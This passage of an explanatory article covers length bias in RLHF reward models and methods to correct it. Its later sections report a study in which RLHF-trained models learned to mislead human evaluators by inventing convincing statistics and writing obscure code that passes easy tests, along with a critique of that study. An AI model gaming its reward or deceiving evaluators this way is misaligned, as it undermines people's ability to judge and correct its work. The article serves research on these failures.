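The win rates come from simulated raters, a set of language models that imitate people's choices and may themselves favour long answers. Such a bias wouldn't fully explain the success of the length-only reward, which produced answers averaging only 118 tokens on WebGPT. When the researchers instead took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty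 kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to write more.

The experiment shows that a reward model fitted to thousands of judgements did hardly any better than a rule that counts tokens, at least according to the simulated raters. The trained models may still have been better than before.

### How a small tilt becomes a large one

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but this slight preference grew in two stages until length came to dominate.

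The first was reward model training. Among several answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model predicted each training label and found that it stayed close to undecided on most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to detect in every pair, while accuracy or relevance looks different each time, so the model learned length first and little else. The researchers therefore blame the reward model as well as the data.

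The second stage is optimisation. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.23-point lead for the longer answer means that raters choose it 55.7% of the time. If two answers are otherwise equal, a program that always keeps the higher-scoring one will choose the longer one every time. The language model then shifts towards longer answers, and the shifted model writes the next batch. If each round made answers 5% longer, they would be 2.7 times as long after 20 rounds. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this process but doesn't reverse it.

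Random errors don't add up in the same way, because they favour the longer answer in some pairs and the shorter answer in others. They can still make the bias worse indirectly. If they hide most of what raters think about accuracy, a consistent preference for length becomes the easiest pattern for the model to learn.

### Balancing the data

The simplest repair is to remove pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each length difference, so that an answer 20 tokens longer, for example, won as often as it lost.

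| Dataset | Correlation of length and score, before → after balancing | Accuracy of the reward model, before → after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little apart from length. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange, where the language model wrote shorter answers than before training (148 tokens) and beat the ordinary trained model 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured length almost as much as before, and the final model won only 44% of the time.

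Another method added pairs instead of removing them. The researchers paired an answer that had lost its comparison with an answer to a different prompt, and labelled the mismatched answer as worse. This trains the reward model to favour answers that fit the question. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 without lowering accuracy. The model trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 139 tokens instead of 230, and they won about half the time against answers from the ordinary model.

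*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes balancing in a commercial Chinese chatbot, whose developers collected about 222,000 comparisons. After balancing and reinforcement learning, the larger of two models still gave longer answers, averaging 380 tokens, up from 306, while the smaller model's answers became slightly shorter. The developers didn't train a version on unbalanced data, so we can't tell how much growth the balancing prevented. Human judges preferred the larger model's new answers in 30% of comparisons and its old ones in 15%, with the rest tied, so some of the extra length may have been useful.

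### Taking length out of the score

Balancing throws away labels. Another option is to keep them all and correct the reward model's score, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount per token. Subtracting a fixed amount assumes that the hundredth extra token raises the score as much as the first.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, avoided that assumption by training a large main reward model and a small one to predict the labels jointly. The small model learned faster, and the researchers added random noise to its input text so that it could pick up little except simple features such as length. Because the small model already accounted for length, training pushed the main model less toward learning it. The researchers then discarded the small model before training the chatbot. But a small model might also learn other simple features that raters have good reasons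 to care about.

The method of Zhao and colleagues (2025) targets length more directly. They first train an ordinary reward model. Next, a small network that sees only an answer's length learns to predict its score, which gives a curve of the length effect. They then continue training the reward model with a combined loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation between the score and the curve's prediction|

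The first term keeps the model close to the human labels, and the second penalises any score that length alone could predict. Training alternates between the two models because the curve changes as the bias shrinks.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data against two simpler methods, a fixed penalty per token and ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of their two base models. For the last two columns, each reward model relabelled 8,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a language model on the new labels.

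| Correction | Reward model right when raters chose the longer answer | Right when raters chose the shorter answer | Length of final answers | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 tokens | 61.7% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 tokens | 62.9% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 tokens | 63.2% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 tokens | 67.3% |

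With the fitted curve, answers became about a third shorter and won more often. The other base model, Gemma2-9B, showed the same pattern, although its win rate rose only from 59.8% to 61.6%. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether people would also prefer the shorter answers.

### What if people really want longer answers?

All these repairs aim for a reward that is unrelated to length, which is right only if length has nothing to do with quality. Zhao and colleagues themselves question that assumption, because people often value detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them. Part of the preference for long answers probably reflects their content, as the human comparisons with length-matched answers suggested.

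The table is ambiguous for the same reason. When raters had chosen the longer answer, the corrected reward model agreed with them seven points less often. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the loss of a shortcut, since a model could match the raters on all of these pairs just by picking the longer answer. But in some of the pairs where agreement was lost, the longer answer may have contained a fact or a step that the shorter one left out. Finding out which explanation is right would require correct labels for those pairs, not just the raters' choices.

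A uniform correction also treats all prompts alike. Asking when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra calls for a one-line answer, but a history of the city needs several paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Bu and colleagues that adjusts the reward to the prompt, which seems better than aiming for zero correlation between reward and length on every prompt.

Length is also unusually easy to correct because a program can count it. No similar count shows that raters overlooked a wrong date.

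### Do trained models become harder to judge?

If raters reward answers that look right, training may produce errors that are harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

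The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked code.

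RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved of their output more often.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
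| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in as much effort after RLHF as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

When arguing for a wrong answer, the trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

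This could create a feedback loop. Companies collect new labels on answers from their newer models. If those models' mistakes are harder to see, raters will prefer more wrong answers, and the next reward model will learn from their choices. Wen and colleagues measured only the first half of this loop, since they didn't train another model on the misled evaluators' verdicts.

### The dispute over the experiment

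*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind the original study and describes problems that the original paper doesn't mention. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded.

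The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors would also be harder to catch.

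Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source.

A preference rater who has under three minutes for two answers, and doesn't look anything up, also has to judge by how an argument sounds. But some raters do check, so ordinary labels contain at least some information about accuracy. The reading task is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical project, and its figures probably exaggerate the effect.

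The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, that experiment used a fixed rule instead of human labels, so it shows what a model can learn from a checker who runs only two easy tests and is only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from raters.
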